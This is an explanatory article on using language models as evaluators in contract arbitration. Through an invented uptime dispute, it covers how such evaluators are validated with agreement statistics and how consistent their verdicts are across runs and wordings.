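# Using AI models to evaluate evidence and contractual compliance in disputes

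## What an AI evaluator is asked to decide in a contract dispute

Arbitration is a private alternative to a lawsuit. Two parties agree, usually in a clause of their contract, that a neutral person or panel will decide their disputes. The arbitrator reads the submissions, sometimes hears witnesses, and issues an award that binds both sides and that courts will enforce much as they enforce a judgment. The parties choose their arbitrator, rather than having the state appoint a judge, so they can pick someone who knows the subject, such as software or concrete. Most arbitrations are held in private, unlike most court hearings. The loser in court can usually appeal, but in most countries a court will set aside an arbitrator's award only on narrow grounds, so the award may well stand even if the arbitrator misread the contract.

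An AI evaluator is a language model asked to decide a question in a contract dispute, such as what a clause means or whether a party breached a duty. Its answer may be the decision itself, or it may be a draft that a human arbitrator corrects and signs, as with the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator.

The main attraction of using AI is saving money and time. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, reports the association's early estimates for its own product, which put costs 35–45% lower and results 20–25% sooner than in ordinary arbitration on documents. A cheaper process could also make it worthwhile to bring small claims that fees would otherwise consume. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* adds that it could enable deals that people now avoid for fear of an expensive dispute. However, a model may make errors, which are hard to undo because awards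 are final, and one that has learned from past awards may repeat their biases. Responsibility is also less clear. A human arbitrator has a reputation to lose, but when a model makes a mistake, the vendor, the institution and the arbitrator who signed the draft can each blame the others.

### A dispute about 156 minutes

In an invented case that later sections also use, a supplier runs an online ordering system for a buyer. In the contract, the supplier promises 99.5% uptime in every 30-day month and "reasonable efforts" to fix defects. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so the system may be down for at most 216 of them. After one bad month, the buyer's monitoring log shows 346 minutes of downtime (99.20% uptime), while the supplier's own log shows 190 (99.56%). The buyer withholds $40,000 of the supplier's fees, and the supplier wants to be paid.

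The uptime promise is what lawyers call a rule. It sets in advance what counts as compliance, so once someone has settled the number of minutes, applying it takes one comparison. "Reasonable efforts" is a standard, which leaves what counts as compliance to be judged after the event. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) illustrates the difference with a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, which is a rule, and a standard for how long a grocery store may take to clean up a spill. The number of minutes is a fact, not a rule or a standard, and the evidence about it conflicts.

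The supplier's own log shows 190 minutes of downtime, so the buyer needs to prove only 27 of the 156 disputed minutes to bring the total to 217 and show that the supplier broke the uptime promise. An evaluator that splits the difference between the logs gets 268 minutes and has decided the uptime question for the buyer without saying so. The supplier could have kept or broken the other promise at either downtime total, because a supplier with 190 minutes might have left a known defect alone for three weeks, while one with 346 might have had engineers working all night.

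People who draft laws and contracts often leave a word like "reasonable" open on purpose. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes such terms in legislation as a way to delegate discretion to the courts, and argues that better document retrieval cannot solve the problem for a model, because no reference material exists for every context. That may be too pessimistic. The closest thing to a test is an experiment by Patel and colleagues, who asked 26 models for the legally reasonable amount of 25 things, such as the number of weeks a building project may run past its completion date. They put the same list to 500 people, about half of whom gave the ideal amount instead. The models' answers mostly stayed within the range of the human ones, but they varied less, and sometimes a model treated a standard as a fixed rule. In the uptime case, that would be an evaluator that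 assumes defects take four hours to fix, whether the defect is a misspelt button or a burnt-out data centre. A full case file might make models less rigid, but the experiment did not test this, because its prompts contained no case facts and demanded only a number.

Rules can also be unclear at the edges. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who described general legal words as having a "core of settled meaning" and a "penumbra of doubt". A ban on vehicles in the park plainly covers a car, but people could argue about a bicycle or a tank on a war memorial. Similarly, a server without power is clearly "down", but it is debatable whether one that takes forty seconds to load a page is. If the buyer's log counts those slow minutes as downtime and the supplier's does not, part of the 156-minute gap comes from a disagreement about what "down" means rather than a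 difference between their clocks.

### The four tasks

It helps to divide a contract dispute into four tasks before giving any of it to a model: interpreting the clause, establishing what happened, deciding whether what happened breached the clause, and setting the remedy.

An evaluator asked to interpret a clause receives the contract, the disputed words and each party's reading of them, and returns a reading with reasons. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) describes how Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge, asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" because a case against an insurer depended on the word. He got a sensible definition. When he tried "toboggan", ChatGPT gave only the sled, though in some regions the word means a knitted cap. Words can also have special meanings within a trade, and a contract between two software firms may contain many such words.

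To establish what happened, the evaluator reads logs, emails, invoices and statements and returns a finding, preferably citing the evidence for it. Models seem to do this well when the evidence is public. When users of the betting site Polymarket dispute the outcome of a real event they bet on, holders of a digital token vote on it through a system called UMA. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) reports that advanced models with controlled access to public information closely matched the final vote results. News reports won't cover the supplier's servers, though, and the uptime file contains two private records that contradict each other.

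*DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) uses a closer parallel from India as an illustration. A truck owner took out insurance on 19 December 2002 and said the truck was stolen on the 23rd. The insurer said the theft happened on the 18th, one day before the policy began. The national consumer commission found for the owner because the police, whose report neither party had written, had found nothing wrong with his account, and a court had accepted that report. The uptime dispute has no such independent record yet, so an evaluator ought to be able to answer that the file lacks enough evidence to decide, or to ask for the hosting company's log.

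To decide breach, the evaluator takes the interpretation of the clause and the findings of fact, and answers yes or no for each duty. For the uptime promise, this step is arithmetic, so any mistake almost certainly happened earlier, in interpreting the clause or counting the downtime. For the reasonable efforts duty, the evaluator must judge at this step whether the efforts were reasonable.

To decide the remedy, the evaluator needs the contract's terms on payment and damages, the parties' demands, and proof of loss. Its output is a sum of money or an order to do something. Even if the supplier did breach, the buyer may have withheld too much. The contract might allow a credit of $6,000 for a month like this one, in which case the buyer would still owe $34,000 of the withheld fees.

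DRAssist, a prototype assistant for human decision-makers in car insurance and domain name disputes, runs several of these tasks in one pass. A language model first turns the raw file into a structured summary of agreed facts, points of disagreement, demands, arguments, earlier cases and policy terms. A model then names the stronger party and marks each demand as accepted or rejected and each argument as strong or weak. Pawar and colleagues require the system to accept at most one of two conflicting demands. An arbitrator would worry that the evaluation can't consider anything the summary leaves out, and that the system can't partly accept a demand, such as by awarding $34,000 of a $40,000 claim.

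### LLM-as-judge and its forms

AI evaluators use a general method called LLM-as-judge, in which a large language model (LLM) grades, compares or classifies texts in place of a person. The method comes from chatbot testing. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) first studied it systematically, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, because human grading of open-ended answers was slow and expensive. Their judge, GPT-4, agreed with human graders on 85% of the votes where neither side called a tie, and the humans agreed with one another on 81%. With ties counted, the figures for the opening question of each conversation fall to 66% and 63%. The material was chatbot output, including a travel blog post about Hawaii, most of the graders were graduate students, and no money depended on the verdicts. The model is long out of date, but the study's three forms of judging are still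 the common ones, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the same three.

One task on the 2023 list is to compare two texts and pick the better answer. Another is to score a single text, say from 1 to 10, often against a rubric, meaning a written list of criteria. The judge can also compare a text with a supplied reference answer. A plain yes/no verdict is not on the 2023 list but is very common in contract work. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), for instance, includes a prompt on whether a clause gives someone outside the contract a right to enforce it. *LegalDrill* (2026) combines two of these forms: one model reasons through a contract question to a yes or no, and a judge model then checks the reasoning against the known answer, which would not be available in a live dispute.

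Each form suits one of the four tasks better than the others.

| Task | Question in the uptime dispute | Form that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Do minutes of very slow service count as "down"? | Comparison of two texts, the buyer's reading and the supplier's |
| Facts | How many minutes was the system down? | Score against a rubric, for the reliability of each log |
| Breach | Did the supplier keep each promise? | Yes/no verdict |
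| Remedy | How much of the $40,000 may the buyer keep? | Comparison with a reference answer, the sum that the contract's own terms yield |

The formats used for AI evaluation don't suit contract disputes in some respects. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) defines the comparison format as a function from an instruction *i* and two responses *r_m* and *r_n* to a choice *s* that is either *m* or *n*. An evaluator using that format cannot answer that both parties have misread the clause, which does happen, so a legal prompt needs a third option. A rubric for the logs would list criteria such as how often each system took a reading and whether anyone could edit the record afterwards. Applying the rubric produces a ranking of the evidence, but somebody still has to use that ranking to work out a number of minutes.

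An evaluator deciding on a remedy could work out what the contract allows before it sees what either party is demanding. Zheng and colleagues tested a similar approach by having GPT-4 grade answers to ten maths questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. GPT-4 passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials, even on problems it could solve when asked separately. When it solved each problem first and was shown its own solution as a reference, it failed in 3 of 20. Twenty trials on maths with a 2023 model are weak evidence for contract disputes, but the precaution takes little extra work.

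### Repeatability, validity and two kinds of independence

If the arbitrator runs the uptime file through the same evaluator a hundred times, repeatability is how often the verdict comes out the same. Validity is how often it matches the reference verdict, an answer from outside the evaluator that is treated as correct. Researchers often report agreement with the reference verdict as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Poor repeatability limits validity. If 70 runs favour the buyer and 30 the supplier, the evaluator is right on that file at most 70% of the time.

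An evaluator can give the same answer on every run and still be wrong. Zheng and colleagues warned that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy", and Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found a clear example among 21 judge models. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, was almost perfectly consistent across repeated runs, scoring 0.992 where 1 is perfect. It also favoured one of the two positions on the page, picking it about 69% of the time when an even-handed judge would pick it 50%. An evaluator like that could find for the buyer in all hundred runs because of where the buyer's brief sat in the file. Some larger models showed almost no such bias (Claude Opus 4.6 was within half a percentage point of even), and the study used general test questions and answers, not legal briefs. Swapping the order of the briefs and running the file again is still an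 obvious check.

Validity is harder to define because the outside standard changes with the task. For the minutes, there is a true number, whether or not anyone can recover it. For reasonable efforts, the best available standard is probably what experienced arbitrators would decide, though they will not all agree. For the meaning of a clause, some scholars deny that any outside standard exists. James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein write that "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning".

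Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, quote that objection and try to get round it. They took real contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated, described an event that would trigger it, and asked readers to predict what the hidden term provided. Lay readers were right about half the time, twice the rate of chance. Practising lawyers were right 59% of the time, and the models 88%. The term the parties signed is a proper reference verdict, but for a slightly different question. A hidden term had one agreed content, while the parties to the uptime contract may never have thought about slow pages, or may have left "down" vague because they could not agree. The models' accuracy also fell to about 60% where the parties had chosen something commercially unusual. Arbel and Hoffman point out that this still beat every human group, but a party that bargained hard for an unusual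 clause would face an error rate of about 40%.

A dispute needs evaluators that are independent in both the statistical and the legal sense. In statistics, evaluators are independent if their errors are uncorrelated. If three evaluators each get one file in five wrong and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 10% of files. If they all get the same files wrong, the majority is wrong on 20%, and the second and third opinions have added nothing. Corbo describes this problem at a larger scale, in which many institutions adopt one algorithm and their failures become correlated, even if that algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives. In law, independence means that the decision-maker has no tie to a party. An evaluator that the supplier trained, or that a vendor runs with the supplier as its biggest customer, fails this test even if every verdict is correct. Three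 models from companies with no tie to either party would pass it, but could all still misread "down" in the same way.

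## How an AI evaluator's judgements are measured

Before anyone relies on an AI evaluator for new disputes, a validation study tests it on disputes that people have already decided. The researchers draw a sample of these disputes, ask several experts for the right verdict in each, run the evaluator on the same files without showing it those verdicts, and count how often its verdicts match the experts'. They then estimate how far off that count could be by chance. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that people who use LLM judges typically leave out this last step.

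### Running a validation study

The sample should resemble the disputes the evaluator will face. For the uptime dispute, researchers should choose closed files on software service contracts at random, including routine ones. They also have to check what each recorded outcome meant. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) found serious labelling mistakes in earlier collections of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has violated someone's rights. One collection from 2019 labelled 5,263 cases as "no violation", but only 1,143 of them were. In most of the others, the court had rejected the application without deciding whether there was a violation. An arbitration archive could mislead researchers in the same way, because an arbitrator who dismisses a claim for being late has not found that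 the supplier met the contract's terms.

A large sample can contain less evidence than its size suggests. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, tested twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. All twelve got 143 of the questions right and another five wrong, so 148 questions did not help distinguish between the models. The questions came from only 34 documents. When Pall treated every question as independent, 36 of the 66 pairs of models differed significantly. Allowing for the shared documents reduced that number to 29. Similarly, ten disputes under one master agreement may all depend on a single unusual definition, and an evaluator that misreads it will get all ten wrong.

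The experts then read the files and write down their verdicts separately. An odd number of experts avoids ties. They also need common instructions, which the legal experts in the Strasbourg study settled on only after going through twelve pilot decisions. Experts there spent about an hour on each decision during training, and the researchers cite a cost of thousands of euros as the reason they analysed only ten cases by hand. Commercial files can be much longer, so small samples will probably remain common.

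To test the evaluator blind, the researchers give it the file as it stood before the decision and remove anything that quotes the award. If the judgment was published, the outcome may have been in the model's training data, and outsiders usually can't check. This is less likely with private awards. The experts need blinding too. When Pall asked two people to recheck some grades, neither knew which model had produced an answer, how other graders had marked it, or what the other person had decided.

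The test should also use the form of verdict that the evaluator will give in practice. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that one model's scores for single texts contradicted its own choices between pairs of texts in 23% of cases. A good result on scoring briefs is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator can pick the winner. The evaluator should also judge each file several times, since its verdict can change from run to run.

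Before comparing verdicts, researchers must decide what counts as a match. Pall found that this choice could reorder a whole ranking. Under text matching against the reference answer, a DeepSeek model came last of the twelve, but it tied for first when a model judge could accept answers that text matching had rejected. The judge accepted 93 of the model's 99 rejected answers. Text matching may have rejected many of them only because of their format, though Pall could not establish the cause. The judge's tolerance for rounding also affected the ranking. One Llama model fell from third place to tenth when Pall moved from requiring exact figures to allowing a 1% margin. Researchers studying remedies would have to decide whether "$40,000 less a $6,000 credit" matches "$34,000", and whether $33,900 does.

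### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Suppose an evaluator and an expert decide the same 100 cases. They agree on 80, and each finds for the claimant (the party bringing the claim) in 60.

| | Expert: claimant | Expert: respondent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator: claimant | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Evaluator: respondent | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Some of that agreement would have happened anyway. If both had drawn their verdicts from a hat at the same 60/40 rate, they would both have found for the claimant in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases and for the respondent in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.52. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement above chance by the most that was available:

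kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58

This evaluator's score falls just below the range of 0.61 to 0.80, which researchers commonly call "substantial". These labels are only a convention, and nobody derived them from the consequences of a wrong award.

Raw agreement is most misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Pall's test included 62 questions on whether two regulatory passages contradict each other, and the right answer to 53 of them was "No". A program that always answered "No" would have scored 85.5%, only six points below the models' average of 91.5%. Two models scored lower than that program would have. One of them, Mistral-7B, got 80.6%, but its other figures imply that it caught all nine real contradictions and raised twelve false alarms, whereas the program would have caught none. Kappa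 ranks Mistral-7B higher, at about 0.50 compared with exactly 0 for the program. In a set of disputes where buyers win nine times in ten, an evaluator could likewise reach 90% agreement by always finding for the buyer, without reading the supplier's brief.

Kappa also depends on how often the claimant wins. If the evaluator and the expert still agree on 80 of 100 cases but each finds for the claimant in 85, chance agreement rises to 0.745 and kappa drops to 0.22, even though the number of mistakes is the same. Kappas from samples with different win rates are therefore hard to compare, and a study should print the full table of decisions beside the coefficient.

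Cohen's kappa handles two raters who have both judged every case. With three or more experts, or with gaps where somebody ran out of time, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha instead. It starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

On the 100 cases above, alpha is 0.59, almost the same as kappa. Alpha can also count some disagreements as worse than others, which is useful for remedies because $34,000 is closer to $33,000 than to nothing. Namazov and colleagues used alpha while training their team of experts, who judged whether short passages selected by software supported the court's finding of a violation. In one batch, the majority said no to 162 of 170 passages. Anyone who said no to every passage would have matched the majority 95% of the time, but the experts' alpha was only 0.53.

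### How many cases are enough

A kappa of 0.58 from 100 cases is a rough estimate. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, is 0.42 to 0.75 by a standard approximation. If the same percentages came from 30 cases, the interval would be 0.29 to 0.88, wide enough to include both poor and excellent evaluators. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 0.08 takes about 400 cases.

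Namazov and colleagues took ten cases in which the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation and collected three sets of extracts from each, two chosen by software and one by a lawyer. A second lawyer read each of the 30 sets and decided whether the extracts supported the finding of a violation and whether they were sufficient to establish it. Three open models then answered the same questions. Llama 3.1 70B did best, with a kappa of 0.40 on sufficiency when it saw no worked examples. Gemma 2 27B got −0.03, slightly worse than chance. With only 30 documents, both estimates were imprecise, with intervals of 0.05 to 0.71 for Llama and −0.35 to 0.31 for Gemma.

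The study by Namazov and colleagues is most useful here as a warning about sample size. They conclude that current open models are not yet reliable enough to judge in the legal domain, which may be true, but 30 documents are too few to establish it. The data would also fit a Llama model that agreed with the lawyer rather well. The sample is also weaker than 30 separate cases would be, because each case appears three times and a single lawyer supplied all the reference verdicts. The models date from 2024, and they were judging extracts rather than deciding who should win.

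### Correcting an observed breach rate

Sometimes the question is about many contracts at once. An institution might run an evaluator over 1,000 closed files to learn how often suppliers breach. If the evaluator reports a breach in 40% of them, the true rate is probably different, because the evaluator makes two kinds of error and they rarely cancel. Its sensitivity is the share of real breaches that it reports. Its specificity is the share of kept contracts that it clears. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, the evaluator reports 90% of the real breaches plus 20% of the contracts that the supplier kept:

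observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.40 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.70 = 0.29

Out of 1,000 suppliers, about 286 breached their contracts, and the evaluator correctly flagged 257 of them. It also wrongly flagged 143 of the 714 that had complied, for a total of 400. With these error rates, the share flagged is higher than the true breach rate when the true rate is below two thirds, and lower when it is above.

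Lee and colleagues took the formula from Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for tests such as medical screening. The formula works only if the evaluator does better than guessing. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the evaluator reports breaches at the same rate whether or not they happened. The formula's denominator is then zero, so no correction is possible.

In practice nobody knows the sensitivity and specificity exactly. They have to come from a calibration set, meaning files that both the experts and the evaluator have judged. The confidence interval must therefore include luck in the calibration set as well as in the main sample. Write *p* for the observed rate, *θ* for the corrected rate, *q₁* for sensitivity and *q₀* for specificity. If there are *n* files in the main sample, and *m₁* breached and *m₀* kept contracts in the calibration set, the approximate variance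 is:

[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *q₀*(1 − *q₀*)/*m₀* + *θ*² *q₁*(1 − *q₁*)/*m₁* ] / (*q₀* + *q₁* − 1)²

The interval is the corrected rate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance, with some small-sample adjustments from Lee and colleagues. With a calibration set of 100 breached and 100 kept contracts, the corrected rate of 0.29 has an interval of 0.18 to 0.37. The uncorrected rate of 0.40 would have a much narrower interval, 0.37 to 0.43, but almost all of it lies outside the corrected interval. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in 10,000 simulated studies with a slightly less accurate judge. Their interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected one almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate.

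Running the evaluator on more files barely reduces the uncertainty, because most of it comes from the calibration set. In this example, about 70% of the variance comes from estimating specificity from only 100 kept contracts. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the experts' time, the set would contain roughly twice as many kept contracts as breached ones.

The institution might estimate the breach rate more precisely without the evaluator. If the experts judged 200 files drawn at random, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, compared with 10 using the evaluator and the correction. Lee and colleagues found that all seven model judges they tried on chatbot comparisons did worse than this simple alternative, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. Their formula shows that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both to do better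 than the alternative. On an easier set of comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

The correction still works if breaches are more common in the new files than in the calibration set, but it assumes that the evaluator's error rates stay the same. That is doubtful for arbitration because parties tend to settle the easy cases, so an evaluator calibrated on ordinary contracts will probably make more mistakes on those that reach a hearing. A similar problem arises when researchers use one calibration set for several groups. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against doing this by default when comparing AI models, and recommends reporting each judge's sensitivity and specificity with their own intervals. An institution comparing breach rates in software and construction should check the evaluator's errors separately in each.

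The correction also does not help individual suppliers. Of the 400 suppliers the evaluator accused, 143 (36%) had kept their contracts. The corrected rate shows that the evaluator made too many accusations, but not which ones were false.

### When the experts disagree

These calculations all treat the reference verdict as correct. Lee and colleagues say in a footnote that they assume humans do not disagree or that some agreed procedure has resolved their disagreement, which is a large assumption in a contract dispute.

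Human verdicts can be inconsistent even on ordinary material. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a collection of graded chatbot answers on which people agreed with one another only 66% of the time. The study also showed human graders pairs of answers in both orders. On complex tasks, the two verdicts differed for about a third of the pairs. Arbitrators with a full file and a duty to give reasons should be more consistent, but the study offers no evidence either way.

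Feng and colleagues score a judge without reference verdicts, by checking whether it keeps its preference when the order of the options changes and whether its preferences form a consistent ranking. Across thirteen models, these scores correlated at about 0.8 to 0.9 with results on tests that have reference answers. The scores are useful for screening, but stronger models tend to be better at everything, so a high correlation across models doesn't show that any one of them is reliable.

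Pall used the more usual method of having a human settle disagreements between models. Two model judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the much smaller phi4-mini, marked answers to the regulatory questions as correct or incorrect. They agreed on 80% of the 874 answers that both marked. Pall then checked 238 items by hand, made up of 174 disputed items and 64 controls. On the disputed items, Pall sided with Gemini 56.9% of the time and with phi4-mini 43.1%. Gemini was clearly ahead on arithmetic, by 44 items to 24, but the two were nearly even on interpreting rules, at 30 to 29. On the controls, Pall agreed with the automated verdict 89.1% of the time.

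The 56.9% is the share of disputed items on which Pall sided with Gemini, not an overall accuracy rate. Pall picked only items on which the two judges had split, so one of them had to be right each time, and guessing would have scored 50%. With 174 items, Gemini's true share could be anywhere from about 50% to 64%. Because the verdicts were one person's opinion, Pall had two volunteers recheck 62 of the items. The volunteers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.65 and with Pall at 0.74 and 0.65, and their verdicts also favoured the two judges almost equally. They were acquaintances rather than regulatory lawyers, so a specialist might have seen a clearer winner. On this evidence, though, neither model could replace the reference verdict, and swapping one model for the other would have changed about a fifth of the marks.

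Some disagreements between experts arise because one of them missed something, such as an email, and a second look settles the matter. Others remain after everyone has read everything. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates what a judge notices from how much weight the judge gives it. In the study, 21 models compared 50,013 pairs of chatbot answers, first overall and then on 87 attributes such as clarity and level of detail. Even when two models chose different winners, they agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons. Seven human raters showed the same pattern on 21 difficult pairs, with 58% agreement on the overall winner and 93% on attributes. Agreement was lower on some very important attributes. The models agreed on only 64% of comparisons of factual accuracy, so their disagreements were not only about weight.

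Arbitrators seem likely to disagree in this way about "reasonable efforts". Two arbitrators could agree that the supplier answered every call within an hour but did nothing about a known defect for three weeks, and still disagree about whether that was reasonable. A validation study can be more informative if it collects the experts' answers on these smaller findings as well as their verdicts. If the evaluator gets the findings right and differs only in how it weighs them, the experts may also disagree with each other about the weighing.

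Cao and colleagues also refitted each judge's weights to reference labels from each dataset, without changing the underlying models. Average agreement with those labels rose from 66% to 72%, and all 21 judges improved. However, the datasets differed in what they rewarded, with one tending to favour longer answers and another to penalise them. Whoever chooses the reference verdicts therefore chooses part of the standard. For example, a panel of experts picked by a suppliers' trade association could produce an evaluator that scores very well in validation but is lenient on slow repairs.

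Taking a majority vote among the experts doesn't remove this problem. Suppose ten arbitrators consider whether a page that takes forty seconds to load is "down", and they vote six to four that it is, so "down" becomes the reference verdict. An evaluator that always answers "down" scores 100%, while one that answers that the clause is ambiguous scores zero. The institution picks the first, and the buyer then wins this point every time, whereas a supplier previously had about a four in ten chance of drawing an arbitrator who read the clause its way. Parties can plan around a predictable answer, but this one came from a single vote among ten people rather than from a court or the contract, and the 100% score doesn't show that the vote was close.

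When ten experts split six to four between two readings of a contract, a study can let them select every reading they would accept instead of making them choose one. If eight of the ten would accept either reading, the question is open, and an AI evaluator shouldn't lose marks for picking one or pointing out the ambiguity. If each group rejects the other's reading, the disagreement is real and the study should report it.

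Researchers can also test whether the evaluator could replace one of the experts. They leave out one expert at a time, measure how closely that person's verdicts match those of the remaining experts, and then do the same for the evaluator. If the evaluator matches the remaining experts at least as closely as the left-out expert does in most rounds, and more often than chance would explain, it agrees with the panel about as well as a human member does. An evaluator that always sides with the majority will do well on this test, sometimes better than a careful dissenter, so its results on the files that divided the experts need a separate line in the table.

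## Whether models read the same contract the same way

Researchers can check an evaluator's consistency by giving it the same case again, which requires no experts or reference verdicts. They can repeat the question, reword it, or show the evaluator one rule instead of the whole set. If the verdict changes, either one of the answers is wrong or the case supports both.

### The same question twenty times

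Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, ran what they believed was the first test of this kind on legal questions. They took 500 decisions of US federal appeals courts in which the judges had split over who should win. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case to about 665 words, with three paragraphs of facts and one arguing each side. It also changed the names, because the original opinions were almost certainly in the models' training data. Three leading models of late 2024 then answered each question 20 times.

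When each question was run 20 times, Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. One differing answer was enough to count a question as unstable, and many of GPT-4o's and Gemini's unstable questions had splits close to 19 to 1. The cases had divided real judges, so answers should vary less in a simpler dispute, such as one over an unpaid invoice.

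A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently. In one free speech case, the outcome depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and the models' answers to that question varied between runs. A contract term like "reasonable efforts" leaves room for the same kind of variation.

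Instability was a weak sign that a question was hard. Only 24 of the 500 questions were unstable for all three models, and about 12 would be expected if the models' instability were unrelated. Stability was not a sign of accuracy either. Claude 3.5 was by far the most stable model, but it agreed with the court only 52.9% of the time, slightly less than GPT-4o at 53.9%. High agreement with the court would be surprising on cases that split the judges, especially when the models work from a two-page summary.

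### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee one answer

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had set the three models' temperature to 0, which is supposed to prevent this. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after computing a score for every possible next token. The temperature controls how random the choice is. At 1, the model draws a token at random according to the probabilities the scores imply. At 0, it always takes the highest-scoring token, so identical scores would produce identical answers.

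However, the scores may differ slightly between runs. Computers round the result of each addition, so a total can depend on the order of the numbers. Suppose a machine rounds every result to two decimal places. If it adds 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 from the left, it gets 1.00, because each small number is rounded away. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.01. A provider's servers may order the same calculation differently from one call to the next, depending on the hardware and the load. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the answer then builds on a different word. A long chain of legal reasoning contains many points where this could happen. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme offer these explanations only as possible causes, since outsiders can't inspect the providers' systems.

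Some newer models give much more consistent verdicts at temperature 0. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B on 40 pairs of answers from general judging benchmarks, which contain no contract disputes. The study used 48 wordings of the instructions, showed each pair in both orders, and ran every combination four times. Two identical runs of Qwen disagreed about 35% of the time at temperature 1 and about 0.6% of the time at temperature 0. The models did not use extended reasoning, which the study found increases variation between runs.

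Lowering the temperature also made Qwen's verdicts depend more on the wording of the instructions. The study's measure of that dependence, which is 0 when wording makes no difference, rose from 0.011 to 0.054. Gemma's rose by less. One model might decide by coin toss on every run, while another always finds for the buyer under half of the possible wordings and for the supplier under the other half. Both would find for the buyer half the time, but repeating a single prompt would reveal only the first model's inconsistency. An arbitrator who runs the uptime file twenty times with the same prompt could therefore mistake the second model for a reliable one.

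### Models as dictionaries

Judges in the United States often give the words of a contract their ordinary meaning, as an ordinary speaker would understand them. Judge Newsom's query about "landscaping" came from *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), where the question was whether the word, in an insurance policy, included installing an in-ground trampoline. Dictionaries had given him little help, so he tried ChatGPT and Google's Bard. He described the experiment in a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result. The models' answers could not have changed the outcome, because other features of the case settled it.

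Newsom argued that models learn from an enormous range of everyday writing, so they may predict how ordinary people use a word. He proposed them as one aid among several. He also listed risks, including that models may invent content or miss speech that never reaches the internet, and that lawyers may try to manipulate the answers.

Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, point out that Google replaced Bard with Gemini three months before the court published the opinion. When they repeated Newsom's queries, the answer changed with the model. Lawyers can still consult an old edition of a dictionary, but they may be unable to consult an old model because its vendor can withdraw it. A contract that names an AI evaluator should therefore specify the version and say what happens if it is withdrawn.

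Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested Newsom's idea on 138 invented insurance claims with policy wording adapted from real contracts. Each claim depended on an ordinary word, such as whether a satnav is a car "accessory". The researchers asked 15 models whether the policy covered the loss, and wrote the question in nine ways:

- One version asked for a plain yes or no, and another put "no" before "yes".
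- One asked whether the policyholder was *not* covered.
- Four asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement, which was either positive or negative.
- Two offered lettered options, in one order and then the other.

The researchers converted every answer to "covered" or "not covered", so a consistent model would have given the same result all nine times. Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and claim met that standard. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 70B changed its overall rate of "covered" answers by 46 percentage points when the statement it was asked to agree with was worded negatively.

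The figure of 9 in 2,070 understates how consistent the models would be in practice. One of the nine wordings asks whether the reader disagrees that somebody is not covered, which people also find confusing. The study gives no figures for how consistently people answer all nine. Several models were very small or old, and three gave the same answer to every claim. GPT-4 was the most consistent, giving the same answer to at least eight of the nine wordings on 68 of the 138 claims. Even so, when the researchers left out the four most troublesome wordings, the five remaining answers all agreed in only a third of the combinations.

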